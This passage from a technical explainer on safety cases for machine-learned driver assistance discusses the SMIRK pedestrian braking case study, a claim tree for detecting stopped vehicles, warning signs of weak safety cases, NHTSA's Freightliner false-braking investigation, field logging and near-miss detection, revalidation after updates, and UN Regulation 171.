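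SMIRK uses radar to find objects with a time to collision (TTC) below 4 s. When it finds one, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects one, an autoencoder checks whether the image is familiar. This second network compresses the image and rebuilds it, and it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. SMIRK applies full braking only if the image passes this check and a few plausibility rules.

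Unlike most of the monitors described so far, the out-of-distribution check is therefore meant to prevent false braking, and its alarm cancels the braking. Borg and colleagues made the cancellation permanent, so SMIRK ignores a rejected object for the rest of the encounter.

This emphasis follows from the hazard analysis, in which the team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but controllable, because the driver can still brake. The team rated false braking as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

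All the images came from the simulator, which had eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids. The team scripted 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with shapes. Because the images varied so little, the team divided the data by figure and shape. They trained the detector on three adults and a cylinder, and the final verification used a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. Engineers from a separate company, who had not helped develop the network, ran that verification.

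| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The system with the check does not meet the last requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets them all. The requirement says that 99 percent of the sequences must pass, but their results use a limit of 3 percent failures. Under the written limit of 1 percent, the detector alone fails on false detections, and the detector with the check fails on repeated misses.

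The check removed 307 false detections within 80 m, but it also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian. All of those pedestrians were within 50 m of the car, and 2,546 of the images showed the construction worker. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the check probably rejected him because his clothing was unlike theirs. A real car with this flaw would be worst at braking for people who work on the road. The paper's discussion of the groups mentions children as the difficult one and does not comment on the worker.

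In the system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In both, the pedestrian started no more than 20 m away. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with shapes, or in 13 more with slightly changed speeds and distances. Even if all 26 scenarios had been drawn independently at random, these results would be compatible with a false-braking rate of 11 percent per encounter.

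The authors' own lessons are useful to anyone attempting a similar case.

- A simulator contains only the objects that somebody put there, so it is poor at showing what the detector might mistake for a pedestrian.
- Scores for object detection confuse people. If the detector draws too small a box around a real pedestrian, the score counts a false detection, although braking would be right.
- The formula for choosing the best network settles the balance between kinds of error, so the whole team has to agree on it.
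- The autoencoder could not recognize the simple shapes when it examined whole images, and it was unreliable for objects closer than 10 m.
- Companies were reluctant to have their names linked to anything that might imply liability. The project largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

### What carries over to a lead vehicle

SMIRK's structure carries over well to the motorway example. A team can copy its limit on repeated misses, its separate results for each group and its use of independent testers, and can split the data by vehicle instead of by figure.

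SMIRK's architecture is a poor match for camera-based ACC and frontal collision avoidance. SMIRK uses its camera only to check objects that the radar has already reported, so if the radar discarded stationary objects, SMIRK would never check the camera image for a stopped car. The 4 s limit corresponds to 111 m at 100 km/h, which is enough for emergency braking but less than the 143 m that ACC needs. Canceling braking for unfamiliar objects would be dangerous on a motorway because the car might then not brake for an overturned trailer.

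SMIRK's results do not carry over either. Its largest position error within 80 m was 12.8 cm. With its camera, a one-pixel error in a pedestrian's height at 80 m would shift a distance estimate by about 4 m, so the 12.8 cm figure cannot be the error of distances estimated from the height of the bounding box. Its test images also contained no bridges, signs or other vehicles, the usual causes of false braking for a car that follows others.

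### A claim tree for the stopped vehicle

AMLAS and many other methods use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence, to present the argument as a tree. The same structure can also be written as a list. The target in this example is illustrative.

- Top claim: on dry motorways in daylight, at up to 100 km/h, the car strikes a stopped vehicle in its lane in fewer than one approach in a million.
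  - The requirements are sufficient: a car that meets them stops in time.
    - Evidence: stopping-distance calculations, measured brake delay, runs with perfect perception.
  - The detector meets the requirements.
    - It does so in the test approaches. Evidence: distance of first confirmed detection, longest run of misses and largest range error, by light and vehicle type.
    - The test approaches represent those on the road. Evidence: the ODD table, and fleet data on how often each condition and vehicle type occurs. (Weakest link)
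  - The whole car stops.
    - Evidence: closed-loop runs, and matching runs on a track.
  - The monitor makes the car brake in time when the detector misses the vehicle.
    - Evidence: runs with and without the monitor, and a count of joint failures.
  - The car recognizes when it is outside the ODD and slows down or warns the driver in time.
    - Evidence: tests in fog, rain and darkness that measure the warning time.
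  - The braking does not endanger the traffic behind.
    - Evidence: false-braking counts, and runs with a following vehicle.

The claim that the test approaches are representative of those on the road is the weakest, because most of the other claims rely on it and no test can prove it. Suppose one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is of a type that both the detector and the monitor always miss. A set of 300 random approaches would have a 74 percent chance of including none of that type. Three million simulated runs would not reveal the problem if nobody had modeled that type. The car would hit one stopped vehicle in 1,000, a thousand times the rate in the top claim.

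A separate obstacle channel that needs no training images makes the safety case less dependent on this claim. Data from cars on the road can strengthen the claim, but only after the cars are on sale.

### Signs that a case is hollow

A reviewer has limited time and usually cannot repeat the tests. These signs are quick to check.

- The results are averages. Ask for the recall on stopped vehicles in the ego lane more than 60 m away. SMIRK's overall figures look fine, and the problem with the construction worker appears only in the results for each group.
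- The test conditions match the training conditions. Ask whether the same road, vehicle or soft target appears in both sets, and who chose the test recordings.
- Nobody has tested the monitor in a moving car. Ask how many detector failures it had to catch, and how many of its alarms came before the car had to brake.
- The car cannot tell when it is outside its ODD. SMIRK excludes fog and darkness, but its final check examines only the area around a pedestrian that the detector has already found. If fog hides the pedestrian, there is nothing to check.
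- The limits in the results differ from those in the requirements, as with SMIRK's 1 and 3 percent.
- The case reports no failures. A team that tested properly will have found some, and the case should say what it did about each.
- The evidence does not name a software version, or names an old one.

A hollow case can describe a safe car. But a reviewer who finds several of these signs has no basis for saying so.

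### False braking on the road

On May 26, 2023, the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Freightliner trucks that braked with nothing in their way. It had received 18 complaints and knew of no crashes. According to CBS News' *US opens probe into Freightliner trucks automatically braking without obstacle in road* (2023), this was at least the agency's third recent investigation into faults in automatic braking.

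NHTSA moved its investigation to the next stage, an engineering analysis, on October 23, 2025. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (NHTSA, 2025) covers an estimated 250,000 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. It includes 347 separate reports that may relate to the problem, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. These are allegations, and the agency has not concluded that the trucks have a defect. The investigation was still active when Land Line covered it in late 2026. The magazine also mentioned a recent recall by Paccar, another truck maker, over automatic emergency braking.

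Only 32 of the complaints had gone to the agency, so anyone relying on public complaints would have missed more than 90 percent of the known cases. Drivers probably never reported most of the brief ones. Daimler, which makes the trucks, says the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by 5 mph (8 km/h).

The number of reports is also a poor measure of the rate. If each truck covers 100,000 km a year, the fleet drives 25 billion km a year. The example target of one false braking event per 2.3 million km would then allow about 11,000 events a year. A fleet with 347 reports over several years could be far better or far worse than the target.

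A comparison within the fleet is more informative. Three generations of Daimler's own braking system had similar failure rates, while another supplier's system, fitted to the same truck models, had a significantly lower claim rate. Roads and driving styles were presumably similar, so the difference probably comes from the systems. The similar rates across Daimler's generations also suggest that the newer ones had not solved the problem. A manufacturer can make the same comparison between its own software versions.

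### What to log

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler, shows what an investigator expects a vehicle to have stored. For each braking event, the agency asks for

- the date, time and mileage
- the speed at the start and end
- the duration and the hardest braking commanded
- whether AEB or another system started the braking
- whether AEB gave a warning, braked partially or braked fully.

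It also asks about the surroundings, such as an overpass or a steel plate in the road. It requests the design's target false-positive rate, the hazard analyses and every relevant design change. A manufacturer with a good safety case already has most of this information.

This list is not enough for a learned detector, because it would show that the car braked but not what the detector reported. The log also needs the images, the detector's boxes with their scores (including those below the threshold), the tracker's chosen target, the monitor's state, the driver's pedal and steering inputs, and the software version. In the BlueCruise crashes, one car saved no sensor data and the other saved only the last two seconds. Ten seconds would cover 278 m at 100 km/h, which is enough to include the whole approach, starting from beyond the ACC detection range.

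### Near misses nobody reported

If the detector misses a stopped car and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash and usually no complaint. The car can still recognize such events and save the data. Useful triggers include

- hard braking by the driver while ACC is on and the system has not requested any braking
- a driver who presses the accelerator during automatic braking, which suggests false braking
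- a stationary vehicle that the detector first reports less than 70 m away
- a monitor that reports an obstacle where the detector reports none.

Software can also find late detections by working backwards from a later image in which the detector found the vehicle. The detector usually has no trouble with a stopped vehicle 30 m away. From the car's own movement, a program can calculate where that vehicle must have been in earlier images and check whether the detector found it there. At 100 km/h, the car was 169 m from the vehicle five seconds earlier, so five seconds of images cover the whole range that ACC requires. This produces labeled examples of late detection even when the driver noticed nothing. Hills and other vehicles may have blocked the view, so people still need to check a sample.

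A team can estimate how many near misses remain undiscovered by comparing two ways of finding them. Borg and colleagues used this technique, capture-recapture, to estimate how much work remained after reviewers had examined their documents. Suppose a team finds 60 near misses from drivers' hard braking and 50 from the backward search, with 30 in both lists. The backward search found half of the near misses in the drivers' list. If it also found half of all near misses, there were about 100, of which 20 are in neither list. The estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. If both tend to find the obvious cases, the true total is higher.

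A large fleet quickly provides evidence that no test program can. If 100,000 cars each drive 15,000 km a year, they cover the 7 million km needed to check the example's false-braking target in less than two days. A manufacturer can collect this evidence before giving new software control of the brakes, by running the software in the background and recording when it would have braked. This method is less informative about misses, because the new software's output doesn't show when they occur.

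### When an update reopens the case

Any change that could make a piece of evidence false requires a review of the claims that depend on it. The claim tree shows which claims those are.

| Change | What the team has to check again |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector or new confidence threshold | Detector results, closed-loop runs, and the monitor together with the new detector |
| New camera or windscreen | Range errors, and all results from images taken with the old one |
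| Compressed network or different computer | Accuracy and delay on the new hardware |
| Higher speed limit for the function, or rain added to the ODD | The requirements table, and everything that depends on it |
| New warning sound or color | How quickly drivers respond |
| No change to the car, but new kinds of vehicle on the road | Whether the test approaches still represent the road |

The last row is easy to forget because no release triggers it. Paterson and colleagues distinguish monitoring the component while it runs from monitoring whether its requirements still make sense. They cite a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. In clinical use, it classified a sample correctly but did not mark all of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified. The team had to revise its hazard analysis even though the software met its requirements.

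The team can rerun all simulations for every release, but track tests are too expensive to repeat in full. The team should repeat the track tests with the smallest margins and explain why the earlier results from the others still apply. For a retrained network, saying that the change was small is a weak explanation, because retraining can alter the network's behavior on images unrelated to the reason for the update.

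### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) entered into force on September 22, 2024, and has a section on the monitoring of systems in operation. It applies to driver control assistance systems, which UNECE (2024) defines as supporting the driver with sustained steering and speed control together. It therefore covers a car that combines ACC with continuous lane centering, but not ACC without steering support or AEB on its own. The driver remains responsible and must watch the road at all times.

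According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a proposal for the regulation requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences to the approval authorities. They must also submit periodic reports with specified data, identify their software versions, and follow UN Regulation 156 when updating the software. A manufacturer that logs only crashes would struggle to produce such reports, because it would not know how far its cars had driven with the system on or how often the system had failed without a crash.

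The rules are still changing. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent a new series of amendments for a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs records Norway's reservation that longer hands-off driving and maneuvers started by the system may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Another proposal, from April, would add processes for managing safety during operation and clarify how to test algorithms that do not follow written rules, whose results may vary from one run to the next (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).
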